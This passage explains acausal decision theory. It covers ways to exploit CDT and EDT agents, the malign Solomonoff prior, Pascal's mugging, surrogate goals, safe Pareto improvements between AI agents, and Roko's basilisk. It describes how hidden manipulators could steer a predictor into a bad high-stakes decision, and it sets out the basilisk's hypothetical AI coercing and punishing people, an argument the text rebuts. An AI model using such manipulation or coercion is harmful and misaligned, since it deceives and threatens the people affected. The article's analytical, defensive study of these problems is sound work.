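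Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest a more cautious buyer, who considers a range of probabilities for each box and judges each purchase by the worst of them. Each box might be the empty one, so he buys neither. He can still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because doing so gets him $1,000 more whatever probability he uses. But he will also turn down some good bets when he is unsure of the odds.

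In *Escaping the Cycle*, Gallow accepts that CDT agents will sometimes lose money predictably. He imagines three boxes arranged in a circle. A predictor, who is right 80% of the time, puts $100 in the box after the one she expects the agent to end up with and a bill for $100 in the box before it. The agent picks a box and can then pay $60 to swap it for the next one. According to CDT, the next box is worth $70 more than his own, whether he expects to keep his box or swap it. He therefore pays $60 for a box he could have picked for free at the start.

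Gallow compares this to a tragedy of the commons, in which people ruin a shared resource even though each acts rationally. The agent cannot bind his later choices, so a series of rational choices can make him poorer. Schwarz objects that such a tragedy can't arise among parties who all want to maximise the same total, as the agent does at each stage here. He thinks the set-up simply favours EDT agents, as Newcomb's problem does.

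EDT agents will also pay to avoid information. In another of Gallow's cases, a predictor who is right 90% of the time fills two boxes, and the agent may take only one. If she expects him to take the first, she puts $100 in it and $110 in the second. Otherwise she leaves the first empty and puts $10 in the second. An EDT agent expects $90 from the first box and $20 from the second, so he prefers the first. But if someone told him what the boxes held, he would take the second, since it always holds $10 more. He would therefore pay up to $70 not to be told. It is unclear whether this counts as exploitation, because even after paying $60 he averages $30, while an agent who is told averages $20.

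*When to take one box, when to take two* gives a clearer example of waste. In a version of the smoking lesion problem, an EDT agent would apparently pay a small sum to find out whether he has the lesion and then smoke whatever the result, though he could have smoked without paying for the test.

### Pretending to be similar

An impostor can exploit a superrational cooperator by showing the signs of similarity he looks for and then defecting.

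Suppose the players face Hofstadter's payoffs: $3 each if both cooperate, $1 each if both defect, and $5 for a lone defector while the cooperator gets nothing. Real partners always make the same choice as the cooperator. A share s of those who seem similar are impostors, who always defect. His average earnings are then:

- If he cooperates: $3 × (1 − s)
- If he defects: $1, because real partners and impostors both defect

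Cooperating no longer benefits him once impostors make up two thirds of his apparent partners. In any prisoner's dilemma, this threshold is the gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection, divided by the gap between the payoffs for mutual cooperation and for cooperating alone. It is 10,000/20,000, or one half, for the two charitable funds, and 99.9% for the twins' game with its prize of $1,000,000.

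The limit falls quickly if real partners are less likely to make the same choice as the cooperator. If a real partner does so with probability q, then with Hofstadter's payoffs, cooperating is better than defecting only if s is below 1 − 1/(7q − 4).

| Chance that a real partner matches his choice | Share of impostors at which cooperation stops paying |
|---|---|
| 100% | 67% |
| 90% | 57% |
| 80% | 38% |
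| 71% | About 0% |

Impostors earn more than real partners, so they spread until the cooperators stop cooperating and everyone gets $1. Impostors as a group would do better if they stayed rare, but no single impostor gains by choosing not to exploit cooperators. The mimics missing from Topper's simulations would also earn more than real partners and spread in the same way.

The cooperator can protect himself by checking more carefully. Suppose 80% of his apparent partners are impostors, so he does worse by cooperating than by defecting. A test that catches three quarters of the impostors and never rejects a real partner would reduce their share to one half, and cooperating would again be the better choice. Testing for general resemblance works poorly because an impostor can share most of the cooperator's reasoning and still defect. The cooperator needs to know whether the other's choice would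 change with his own. FairBot can demand a proof that its opponent will cooperate only because it can read the opponent's code.

Parties that never meet can't show each other false signs of similarity. The cooperator may still misjudge how many distant reasoners would cooperate if he did, and the same limits apply to his estimate.

### Doubting that one is real

A CDT agent who suspects he is the predictor's simulation has a causal reason to care what the predictor predicts. In Newcomb's problem, a simulated agent who takes one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real agent's box. If the agent thinks he is equally likely to be real or simulated, the expected value of taking one box is higher than that of taking both by 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500. This assumes a simulated agent wants the real one to get the money.

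A manipulator could use this doubt to obtain favours. Suppose she asks an agent for a favour that leaves him 1 unit worse off if he is real. She says that she may have simulated him, and that the real agent gains 2.5 units if the simulation agreed. A CDT agent who thinks he is the simulation with probability c agrees if 2.5 × c exceeds 1 − c, which happens when c is above 2/7, or about 29%.

The value of c depends on how he counts copies of himself. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* models a predictor who is right 75% of the time by having her toss a coin. Applied to the favour, the model works as follows. On tails, she simulates the agent and does what she promised. On heads, she runs no simulation and decides at random whether to give the benefit. The agent could be the real person after heads, the real person after tails, or the simulation after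 tails. There are two common ways to assign the probabilities:

- "Halfers" keep the chance of tails at 1/2 and divide it between the two agents who exist after tails, so c is 1/4.
- "Thirders" treat the three possibilities as equally likely, so c is 1/3.

Philosophers have the same disagreement about Sleeping Beauty, who wakes once or twice depending on a coin toss and can't tell the wakings apart. Here a halfer refuses the favour and a thirder agrees to it. In Newcomb's problem, both would take one box because the million is so much larger than the thousand.

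The thirder does what would have looked best in advance. A policy of agreeing gives up 1 unit to raise the chance of the benefit from 25% to 75%, which is worth 1.25 units. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* proves a general version of this result. If the other parties' behaviour varies smoothly with the agent's policy and they randomise independently each time they act, some way of counting makes the best advance policy acceptable under CDT. If their behaviour can jump, no reasonable way of counting works in some problems.

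The manipulator can defraud a thirder who trusts her too easily. If she runs no simulations and never gives the benefit, he loses 1 unit by agreeing. When he allows for this possibility, the probability that he is a simulation goes down, and he should agree only if he is more than 80% sure her offer is genuine.

He should also ask how she makes her predictions. *When to take one box, when to take two* describes a town of Norwegians and Italicians in which a predictor might use church membership lists or bowling scores. Such records cannot have the agent's thoughts, so the paper recommends taking both boxes. It argues that only a detailed simulation of a person's thinking could make nearly perfect predictions. Such a simulation is far beyond current technology, and quantum physics rules out an exact copy. The argument for doubt also assumes that a simulation would be conscious. If simulations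 would not be conscious, a conscious agent knows that he is not one.

### Shaping what an idealised predictor expects

Solomonoff induction is an idealised method of prediction that considers every computer program that could have produced the data so far. It favours short programs, and each extra bit of length halves a program's initial weight. These initial weights are called the Solomonoff prior. Paul Christiano argued that agents in other universes could manipulate a predictor that used it. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* develops his argument, which runs roughly as follows:

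1. Some short programs describe whole universes with simple laws, and intelligent life develops in some of them.
2. Some of the inhabitants care about what happens elsewhere, and work out that predictors in other universes may use the Solomonoff prior.
3. They choose a place in their own universe that is easy to specify, and write out there the data that one of these predictors has seen. A program that simulates their universe and reads the output from that place now fits the predictor's data perfectly.
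4. When the predictor faces an important decision, they change the output to whatever will make it act as they want.

The manipulators' influence depends on how long their program is compared with the honest one. An honest program has to describe the laws of the predictor's universe and the location of its sensor. The manipulators' program has to describe the laws of their universe and the place where they write, but not the data, which they work out themselves. Suppose the honest program is 1,000 bits long. If the manipulators' program is 1,010 bits long, it has about a thousandth of the honest program's weight and barely affects the prediction. If it is 990 bits long, it has about a thousand times the weight and almost entirely determines the prediction.

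The manipulators might save some bits by copying only data that matter. If one sensor in a million guides an important decision, an honest program needs about 20 bits to pick it out. The manipulators would look for such sensors anyway, so their program might not need those bits.

The predictor gets most of its forecasts right and then makes a bad one when the stakes are high. The target of an acausal threat might protect itself by refusing to think about the manipulators, but the predictor can't, because its method considers every program. It discards a program once that program makes a false prediction, so the damage is limited if the predictor can reverse its mistakes. Other manipulators' programs may still mislead it in a later decision.

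The most obvious objection is that no computer can carry out Solomonoff induction exactly. The manipulators live inside a program, so they can't either, and would have to predict the behaviour of something too complex for them to run. *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* discusses the objection that the manipulation works only if using the prior takes much more computing power than understanding it well enough to control it. One reply there is that such gaps are common, since algorithms that solve the same problem often differ greatly in efficiency.

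A practical predictor could also give less weight to programs that take a long time to run. This would count against programs that simulate whole civilisations, but an honest program that simulated the predictor's own universe would be slow too. The weights also depend on the programming language, and in some languages the honest program may be shorter. Manipulators with opposing goals might cancel each other out, unless they used acausal trade to agree on a common aim. The argument describes how such manipulation could happen, but we can't use it to estimate how likely the manipulation is, because nobody can calculate the lengths of the competing programs.

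### Pascal's mugging

Pascal's mugging depends on a tiny probability of an enormous payoff, whereas the schemes above can work with ordinary probabilities and modest stakes. In Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* (2009), a mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet, which is worth one happy day to Pascal. The mugger claims to have magical powers and offers 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life in return. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger will deliver at one in 10 quadrillion. On average, he would gain 100 happy days and lose one, so he hands over the wallet.

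The mugger only has to name a large enough number. He doesn't need to predict, resemble or simulate Pascal. Yudkowsky introduced the problem in *Pascal's Mugging*, where he pointed out that a prior that favours simple hypotheses offers little protection, because the payoff can grow much faster than the length of its description. A few symbols can describe a tower of exponents, 3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3 and so on, with more than 7 trillion levels. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* replaces the magic with plausible claims about how everyday actions might, with a tiny probability, affect humanity's long-term future.

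Pascal could protect himself by capping the value he places on any outcome. If nothing could be worth more to him than a million happy days, the mugger's offer would be worth at most a ten-billionth of a day. He could also become more doubtful as the promises grow, as he does at first when he thinks the mugger is much less likely to repay 20,000 livres than 100. If the probability always fell at least as fast as the payoff rose, a bigger promise would never make the offer more attractive.

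An upper limit on value wouldn't help the CDT buyer, who loses 25 cents on a $1 box. But a manipulator can also combine an agent's doubt about whether he is a simulation with a Pascal's mugging. Even if he thinks there is only a one-in-a-million chance that he is her simulation, he would give up 1 unit of value to do her a favour if she promised the real agent a benefit of 10 million units. He could protect himself by limiting how much he values the benefit, without settling how to count copies.

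## Ways to deter threats or reduce their harm

An agent that expects threats can refuse just often enough that threats no longer benefit those who make them, or it can arrange for a failed threat to do little real damage.

### Refusing some greedy demands

Yudkowsky's Fair Policy is meant to make greedy demands unprofitable without destroying more value than necessary. Arbital's *Ultimatum Game* points out that if two players who follow evidential decision theory (EDT) play the ultimatum game over $10, the proposer keeps $9. Once the responder has heard the offer, refusing it would only be evidence of a worse outcome for him, so he takes the $1.

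*Probabilistic Negotiation* explains Yudkowsky's rule for splitting $10. The responder accepts a greedy demand for x dollars with a probability slightly below 5/x, so the proposer averages a little less than $5 however much she demands. He doesn't punish her more than that, because she may have made an honest mistake about what is fair. If she asks for $6, they lose about $1.67 on average, whereas they would lose all $10 if he refused every unequal split.

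How well the rule works depends on what other people do. Suppose he accepts a demand for $9 with probability 4.9/9, or about 54%, so that the proposer averages $4.90 from people like him. If a share g of the population always gives in, and she can't tell them apart from people like him, demanding $9 earns her 9g + 4.9 × (1 − g) on average. This is more than $5 if g is above about 2.4%. Refusing more often raises this threshold.

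| Chance that he accepts a demand for $9 | Her average from people like him | Share who must always give in for the demand to pay | Average loss to the pair when she demands $9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54% | $4.90 | 2.4% | $4.56 |
| 50% | $4.50 | 11% | $5.00 |
| 33% | $3.00 | 33% | $6.67 |
| 0% | $0 | 56% | $10.00 |

If the responder widens his margin slightly, accepting 50% of demands for $9 instead of 54%, he loses only about 4 cents per demand, and the proposer needs more than four times as many people to give in. But if he applies the same margin to smaller demands, he accepts only 75% of honest requests for $6 instead of 82%. Neither margin protects people who always give in if the proposer can recognise them, since she can demand $9 from them and $5 from everyone else.

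DiGiovanni, who objected that the rule deters only proposers who respond to it, also discusses a second proposal by Yudkowsky, for agents who honestly disagree about what is fair. Each agent starts with the outcome it considers fair and then makes a series of concessions. Every concession makes the outcome worse for the agent making it and slightly worse for the other agent. For example, if an agent thinks it is fair for each of them to get 100, its next offers might be 98 for itself and 99 for the other, then 96 and 98.

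Suppose Alice and Bob are dividing 100 units. Alice thinks an even split is fair, while Bob thinks he should get 60. They could settle on an outcome that gives Alice just under 40 and Bob just under 50. This wastes about 10 units, but neither gains from a self-serving idea of fairness, because each gets slightly less than the other's standard would have given them. *Cooperative Oracles* formalises this approach by giving each player a "fair set", the outcomes in which that player does not feel exploited.

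Graded refusal is much less attractive when the threatener loses little by carrying out the threat. In the earlier threat game, the target gives the threatener 10 units if he gives in. If he refuses and she carries out the threat, he loses 100 and she loses only 1. To make threats unprofitable, he has to give in less than one time in eleven. If she threatens him anyway, he loses about 92 units on average, hardly better than the 100 he would lose by always refusing.

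### Giving threateners a harmless target

A surrogate goal is an added goal, harmless if frustrated, that an agent adopts so that threats are aimed at it instead of at what the agent values. The researcher Tobias Baumann introduced the idea. Suppose a threat would do 100 units of harm and the target gives in four times out of five. The threatener carries out the threat the remaining time, so the expected harm is 20. A surrogate goal would change this as follows:

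1. The target changes his own goals so that he also cares about something worthless, such as whether a particular statue stays intact. He now minds its destruction slightly more than the original 100 units of harm.
2. He makes sure that potential threateners know about the change.
3. A threatener compares her options. Threatening the statue is at least as persuasive as the original threat, and smashing it costs her a little less than doing the original harm. She therefore threatens the statue.
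4. The target responds as he did before, giving in four times out of five.
5. When he refuses, she smashes the statue and leaves everything else alone.

The expected harm to what the target originally valued falls from 20 to near 0. He still faces the same demands and gives in to them just as often, so the threatener loses nothing and has no reason to resist the change.

He can't get this result by only pretending to care about the statue, because she would go back to the original threat if he would always let her smash it. But according to the April 2026 research agenda of the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, he doesn't necessarily need to change his preferences in general, since a suitable policy for answering threats is enough. Under that policy, he must be as likely to give in to a threat against the surrogate as to an equally credible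 threat against what he really values.

The threatener has to be very confident that the target will follow this policy. With the payoffs of the threat game, the original threat earns her 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 1 = 7.8 on average. If she loses nothing by smashing the statue, threatening to smash it earns her 8 on average, but only if he is sincere. Once she thinks there is more than a 2.5% chance that he would never give in over the statue, she does better with the original threat. The agenda therefore allows for surrogate threats that she loses noticeably less by carrying out, to compensate her for this risk, though in this game even removing her whole loss offsets only that 2.5% chance.

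The target should also adopt the surrogate goal before making his other bargaining decisions, so that he makes them as someone who cares about the goal. If he first decides how firmly to resist threats, he may reason that only a statue is at stake and resolve never to give in. The threatener would then ignore the statue.

A surrogate goal could in principle work without any contact between the target and a distant threatener, if the threatener can predict that the target has adopted it. But it can't redirect a threat that the threatener settled on without considering how the target might change his own goals.

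### Changes that make nobody worse off

A surrogate goal is approximately a safe Pareto improvement (SPI), a change in how agents bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off, whatever their original strategies were. Agents can agree to an SPI without agreeing on what is fair or who would have won.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) introduced the idea with a story about two countries that both want an oil-rich desert. Each parliament appoints a commission to decide whether to demand the desert and whether to raise an army. A country with an army can overrun one without, so by default both commissions raise armies. The table gives the payoffs when both countries have armies or neither does, with the first country's payoff first.

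| | Second demands the desert | Second refrains |
|---|---|---|
| First demands the desert | −3, −3 with armies; 1, 1 without | 2, 0 |
| First refrains | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

The parliaments can't predict what their commissions will do, but they can agree that neither commission will raise an army and that both must act as if two demands would still give each country −3. The commissions then decide using the same payoffs as before, so they should make the same demands. Whenever they would have gone to war, each country now gets 1 instead of −3, and all other outcomes stay the same. The parliaments can therefore see that neither country will do worse, without knowing how often each commission will demand the desert. If each does so a quarter of the time, as in the game's symmetric equilibrium, each country's average payoff rises from 0.75 to 1.

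The pretence is necessary because each commission would do better by demanding the desert, whatever the other did, if they used the real payoffs for a dispute without armies. Both would then demand it and get 1, which is worse for a country that would otherwise have got 2.

Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that every SPI is the outcome of some program equilibrium, as long as the default gives each player at least her worst case. In the desert example, each parliament's instruction applies only if the other parliament gives a matching one. Otherwise its commission raises an army and demands the desert, so neither country gains by failing to give the matching instruction.

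Their method for finding SPIs relies on two assumptions about the commissions. The first is that they never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the opponent does, and that removing such options doesn't affect their other choices. The second is that they play games with the same structure in the same way, though Oesterheld and Conitzer acknowledge that the names of options or the surrounding context can affect how people play. The first assumption becomes doubtful if the commissions can make further commitments of their own. Even with both assumptions, finding an SPI is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every large game.

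Sometimes one player can create an SPI alone. In another of their examples, two robots share a resource, and each owner prefers a different project. Robot 1 has an incentive to steal the resource, so Robot 2 keeps the resource under tight control, which slows both robots down. Robot 1's owner can instruct it never to steal, but to choose between projects as if the old payoffs still applied. Robot 2 can then relax its control. Both owners gain at least 1 unit, whichever projects the robots choose.

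*Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) extends the approach to outsiders who decide which game other people will play. Someone designing the rules of an interaction could sometimes show that one set of rules is better than another without predicting how the players will behave under either.

### Promises that others can check

A country may find it hard to prove that its commission treats a harmless dispute like a war, especially if the decision is made in someone's head. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, look for SPIs that rely only on promises others can check afterwards. In their example, melting ice opens a seaway between two countries. Each can claim the disputed part by sending its navy or by making an announcement. Each could also claim the whole seaway, but doing so leaves it worse off whatever the other does, so by default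 neither does.

The countries agree to settle the matter with a "token game". Each secretly writes "navy" or "announcement" on a piece of paper, and they reveal their papers together. They have promised in advance what they will do in the real dispute for each possible result. If one wrote "navy" and the other "announcement", for example, they hold a lottery. Both countries claim the whole seaway whoever wins, but the winner sends its navy and gets 8, while the loser makes an announcement and gets −1. The country that wrote "navy" has a two-thirds chance of winning, so on average it gets 5 and the other gets 2.

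| What the countries choose | Original payoffs | Token game payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Both make announcements | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 |
| One sends its navy | 5, 0 | 5, 2 |
| Both send their navies | −10, −10 | −4, −4 |

Every payoff v in the original game becomes 0.6v + 2 in the token game. (The paper prints −5.5 for two navies, but its formula gives −4, which the countries could get from an even lottery between war and joint announcements.) Because all the payoffs change by the same formula, the countries have the same reasons as before to choose each option. Each country also does at least as well in every case. A fast algorithm can find token games like this one. Countries could also promise not to use certain options, but deciding whether any such promise is an SPI is NP-complete.

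In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) also let the players make payments and promise to destroy some of their own payoff. Destroying value can keep the payoffs in the right proportions when the players can't otherwise raise one player's payoff without raising the other's.

Their most unusual proposal brings in an outside investor. Suppose two drivers each get −9 if neither swerves and 3 if both do. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 5. The drivers write their choices on paper as before, but promise to swerve whatever they wrote. They then make payments that leave each with the payoff their written choices would have produced. If both wrote "drive straight", each must go from 3 to −9, so each pays 12. The 24 units go to an investor who bought the right to this payment in advance.

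In the equilibrium where each driver goes straight one time in six, both do so one time in 36. The investor's contract is then worth 24/36, or two thirds of a unit. If the investor pays that much, each driver gains a third of a unit, whatever the two of them write. The contract works like insurance in reverse, since the drivers receive a fixed sum at the start and pay out when things go badly. They must not learn the price until they have made their choices, because they could infer from it what the investor expects them to do.

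Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested all their methods except the investor scheme on random two-player games, using 50,000 games for each size from three to nine options per player. Token games with payments produced SPIs much more often than earlier methods, and the gains were larger. But payments also made it harder for the players to agree on one SPI, since payments could shift the gains from one player to the other.

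### Renegotiating after incompatible demands

The parliaments in the desert story have no definite beliefs about what their commissions will do. But an agent confident that its opponent will back down may see little need for an SPI, and may worry that accepting one would weaken its position. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) examines whether agents this confident would still agree to SPIs if they act through programs that can read each other's code.

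In one example, two AI assistants are scheduling a meeting for their employers. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first employer and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth 1 to the first and 3 to the second, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If each assistant expects the other to yield, both insist on their own employer's favourite slot, and no meeting takes place.

The assistants could use renegotiation programs instead. Such a program works in three steps:

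1. It checks whether the other program also renegotiates. If not, it follows its ordinary strategy.
2. If the other program does renegotiate, it works out what would happen if both followed their ordinary strategies.
3. If both programs propose the same improvement on that result, they adopt it. Otherwise they keep the original result.

Here they could agree to meet in slot 3 whenever they would otherwise fail to meet. Both still insist on their favourite slots at first, so neither gives up any bargaining power. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes a similar arrangement in which agents that can't agree simulate a war and honour the result instead of fighting. It cites single combat between champions as a historical precedent.

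The programs still have to propose the same improvement. DiGiovanni and colleagues partly solve this by letting each program announce a set of results it would accept. If the sets overlap, a fixed rule picks a result from the overlap. Each program can also adjust its set to the other's, so it can offer a poor fallback to a program that accepts little else without losing a better deal with one that accepts more.

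DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, each agent loses nothing by adding fallback results in which the other does no better than it would by conceding completely. If both agents do this, neither ends up worse off than if it had conceded completely. In the scheduling example, each employer then gets at least 1.

In the threat game, the target loses 10 if he concedes completely, and the threatener gets 0 if she concedes completely by dropping the threat. If she threatens him and he refuses, they could fall back on an outcome where he loses 10 and she gains nothing, for instance because he destroys what she asked for. This would leave him 90 units better off and her 1 unit better off than if she had carried out the threat, but she would be no better off than if she had left him alone.

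The theorem assumes that:

- the agents choose their programs independently and can read each other's code exactly;
- each agent is certain that others won't punish it for being willing to renegotiate or for adding these fallback results;
- the fallback results are actually available, which may require the agents to use lotteries;
- the rule for picking from the overlap never makes anyone worse off when the agents add results that everyone likes at least as much as the current one.

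DiGiovanni and colleagues show that agents with conflicting interests can still fail to improve on complete concession, even if they renegotiate repeatedly. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* points out that readable code also has a drawback, because aggressive commitments are more tempting when others can verify them.

### Obstacles to using safe Pareto improvements

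The Center on Long-Term Risk expects advanced AI systems to use SPIs by default, but does not consider this certain. Its agenda describes several things that could go wrong.

Agents may insist on different safe Pareto improvements (SPIs), which would recreate the bargaining problem that SPIs are meant to solve. Under the 2024 theorem, each agent loses no more than it would by conceding completely, but that could still be a great deal in a dispute over something vital.

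Agents may also demand more when conflict would harm them less, just as people with insurance may take more risks. In the threat game, a refusal that leads to the fallback result leaves the threatener no worse off, so she gains by threatening if there is any chance that the target will give in. The agenda acknowledges that the 2024 paper's main program has this weakness, because it offers the fallback even to opponents who bargain more aggressively. Making the offer conditional on their restraint seems to solve the problem, but the researchers have not yet confirmed this formally.

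DiGiovanni had raised a similar objection to Yudkowsky's series of concessions. He imagines a friendly AI system bargaining with a hostile one that expects it to back down. If the hostile system agrees to make gradual concessions, the friendly one will know that a costly conflict is no longer possible and may ask for more. The hostile system therefore refuses to take part.

The friendly system could promise not to ask for more, but that promise can be defined in more than one way. "Participation independence" requires an agent to make the same demands as it would if the other agent had declined the SPI. "Foreknowledge independence" is stricter and requires the same demands the agent would have made if it had known in advance that the other would decline. An agent that demands 60% of a resource whether or not its opponent takes part, but would have demanded only 50% if it had never expected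 an SPI, meets the first standard but not the second. Researchers don't yet know which standard opponents would insist on.

Either promise is hard to verify because it concerns what an agent would have done in circumstances that never arose. Surrogate goals may help, because if an agent adopts one and leaves all its bargaining to a successor that shares it, others might only need to check that the successor has the new goal.

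Oesterheld has pointed out a gap in the argument for SPIs. An SPI may be better for everyone than the default, but this doesn't show that it is better than every other strategy an agent could choose. In the desert story, a parliament might prefer to order its commission to demand the desert with an army and hope the other country gives way. The 2024 theorem is meant to close this gap by comparing renegotiation with any program an agent might otherwise have used, but it holds only under the assumptions above.

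Finally, an early decision could rule out SPIs altogether. An AI system might bind itself to a crude demand that leaves no room for renegotiation. Developers could also rule out SPIs while trying to make the system safe. If they forbid it to change its values without human approval, and a war then kills everyone who could approve, the system can no longer adopt a surrogate goal. The agenda suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the system cannot consult humans. However, waiting is also risky, because surrogate goals may work only if agents adopt them before making other bargaining commitments.

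### Making commitments tentative

Two agents in a commitment race may lock in incompatible demands before either can check what the other has done. The "boomerang" protocol tries to prevent this with a compulsory delay. Agents register their commitments in a shared system, such as a blockchain or an international body, and no commitment is binding until a fixed period has passed. The main rules are:

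- Until the period ends, an agent can decide to withdraw its commitment.
- The agent submits its final decision in sealed form before the deadline and reveals it afterwards. Anyone who learns the decision early can cancel the commitment, so agents have a reason to keep it secret.
- An agent whose deadline is later can make its decision depend on the decision of an agent whose deadline is earlier, but not the other way round.

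Suppose Alice and Bob are playing Chicken. Each loses 100 if they crash. If only one swerves, that driver loses 20 and the other gains 10. After one second, Alice commits to driving straight. Bob does the same a second later, before seeing her commitment. Under ordinary rules they would crash. With a one-minute delay, Bob has time to notice the problem and submit a sealed decision to withdraw if Alice doesn't. She keeps her commitment, so he swerves.

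Another rule lets them use the delay to find a better deal. Bob offers to stop his car, declare Alice the braver driver and pay her 1 unit if she stops too. He makes this a new commitment with a later deadline and lets her make her decision depend on it. He then loses 1 instead of 20, and she gains 11 instead of 10.

The protocol still rewards whoever commits first, and Bob could drive straight anyway to build a reputation for ruthlessness. Agents might also avoid the delay by having a trusted go-between submit their sealed decisions, or by committing outside the system. The protocol works only if the shared system is more convenient or more credible than the alternatives, which probably requires most agents to be using it already. Parties that never meet have no shared system in which to register anything, so the protocol can't slow a race between them to commit first.

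## Roko's basilisk and how common acausal threats would be

The best-known acausal threat is Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment in which a future AI system punishes people who knew it might exist one day and did not do all they could to bring it about. A LessWrong user called Roko posted it in July 2010. The name refers to a mythical reptile that kills with a glance, because hearing the argument is supposed to put people in danger.

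### The argument

Roko was criticising Yudkowsky's idea that an AI system should pursue humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they had thought about it for longer. He suggested that such a system might have committed itself to punishing anyone who knew about threats to humanity's survival but did not give all their disposable income to reducing them. According to the Alignment Forum's reference article *Roko's basilisk*, he granted that this would be unjust, but called it "the kind of unjust thing that is oh-so-very utilitarian".

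The argument has six premises. Each asserts one of the conditions for a threat without contact, given here in brackets.

1. The system would benefit if people had helped more, because it would have existed sooner and could have done more good. (The threatener gains from compliance.)
2. It will be powerful enough to punish those who did not help. (She can do the harm.)
3. It will know who had thought about it and what they did. (She can tell who would comply. Most acausal threats need a prediction for this, but this system comes later and might find out from records.)
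4. It will punish them even though the past is fixed, because it follows something like timeless decision theory, the forerunner of FDT. (She is bound to carry out the threat.)
5. People today can work out that it will do so. (The target can model her.)
6. Some of them will help because they have worked this out. (The target's choice depends on her policy.)

Roko concluded that nobody should build this kind of system. Many later accounts got this backwards and described his argument as an appeal to support Yudkowsky's work.

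### How it became famous

Most commenters on LessWrong rejected the argument. Yudkowsky, who founded the site, called Roko an idiot, deleted the post and banned the subject for several years. Roko had mentioned that the idea gave someone at Yudkowsky's institute terrible nightmares, and Yudkowsky said he wanted to spare others the same.

The ban attracted attention instead. An editor at RationalWiki inferred from it that LessWrong's users believed the argument, and the ban made it hard for those users to explain that they didn't. In 2014 the webcomic xkcd mentioned the basilisk, and Slate called it "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time". The basilisk was in the news again in 2018 because Elon Musk had looked up a pun on "Roko" and "Rococo".

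Yudkowsky later wrote on Reddit that he had been shocked to see someone publish an idea that its author said would harm whoever read it. He had never thought Roko's version was right, but he feared that some variant might work, and he saw no benefit to anyone in spreading it. RationalWiki's entry *Roko's basilisk* quotes him as giving a probability of "~0" that a friendly AI would torture people for not helping it, and as calling the deletion "a huge mistake".

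### Where the argument fails

Once the system exists, nothing it does can change who helped to build it, so punishing people only uses up resources. A CDT system would therefore punish no one. Neither would an EDT system with good records, because it already knows who helped and its decision would give it no further evidence about them. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* makes a similar point about distant superintelligences, which may have nothing left to influence if they already know everything people on Earth have done. Only a system that judges policies from an earlier standpoint, as a UDT system does, might punish people.

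Even a UDT system would punish people only if the policy's expected benefit exceeded its expected loss. Suppose nobody would help without the threat, and let r be the chance that a person helps because the system's policy is to punish. If the system gains 10 units from each person's help and loses 1 from each punishment, the benefit exceeds the loss when 10r is more than 1 − r. So r must be above 1/11, the same threshold as in the earlier threat game. But Roko's system is supposed to be benevolent, and if it also counts 100 units of harm to each person it punishes, r must be above about 91%.

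Roko could reply that much more is at stake. If each person's help might save many lives and is worth 10,000 units, the policy has a net benefit once r is above about 1%. The argument therefore depends on how large r is.

For people alive today, r is close to zero because they can't model the system well enough. The Alignment Forum article describes a case in which the threat might work. Alice has read the source code of Bob, a program that will run after her lifetime. Bob will do things she likes if she leaves him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes otherwise. If his policy were different, she would know and could act differently. People frightened by the basilisk haven't read the system's code, because the system doesn't exist. They are reacting to a story, and would react the same way whether or not the eventual system punished anyone.

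In 2014 Yudkowsky wrote that nobody on Earth, himself included, knew enough to make themselves vulnerable to this kind of blackmail even if they tried. He also pointed out that the system would do best if people believed the threat and it then avoided the effort of carrying it out. To be sure that the system wasn't bluffing, a person would need the sort of knowledge that FairBot gets by reading its opponent's code. He saw no reason why anyone would work to acquire that knowledge, since having it would give a blackmailer an incentive to follow through.

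Without the code, people could try to work out what any system with these goals would do, and Fox suggests something similar for trade. General reasoning doesn't give a clear answer here, because philosophers have argued for decades about whether it is rational to carry out a threat that has failed. A person's guess that the system would punish him is therefore at best very weakly linked to its actual decision.

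Other possible systems might also make the opposite demand, punishing everyone who hurried the development of AI or everyone who gave in to blackmail. Suppose a person loses 10 units by giving in and 100 by being punished. He gains by giving in only if punishment is more than 10 percentage points more likely when he refuses than when he gives in. The Conversation's *Elon Musk, Grimes, and the philosophical thought experiment that brought them together* compares the basilisk to Pascal's wager, and an old reply to Pascal is that there are many possible gods. This reply is weaker than the others, because the opposing demands need not cancel out exactly. If the punishment could be unlimited, even a tiny difference in probability would seem decisive. This is the same problem as Pascal's mugging, and a cap on how much any outcome can matter answers both.

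Finally, people can refuse. In a 2010 comment, Yudkowsky proposed engaging in all beneficial acausal trades and ignoring all acausal blackmail, although nobody has yet shown formally how to do this. A threatener can usually give the same argument for never backing down. But here only the system can adapt, because it can see what people did and they can't see what it will do. If it sees that hardly anyone would have given in, a policy of punishing them was never worth having. Slate described the basilisk as dangerous only to people committed to timeless decision theory. If anything, such people are safer, since FDT recommends refusing a blackmailer who adapts to her target.

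The targets can also influence whether the threatener ever exists. Yudkowsky said that if he expected an AI design to torture people, he would "just build a different AI instead". Someone might still build a cruel system that hurts people whatever they did or believed. That risk is a reason to care about who builds AI and how, but obeying an imaginary threat offers no protection, because nobody knows what such a system would demand.

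### If the argument is frightening

Reading about the basilisk does not put anyone in danger, and nobody needs to do anything because of it. Readers can conclude this without settling which decision theory is correct, because a CDT or EDT system would have no reason to punish people for the past, and a UDT system would have no reason to punish people whose choices didn't depend on its own. Readers also don't need to check every new variant, since each one still requires a target who can model the threatener in detail.

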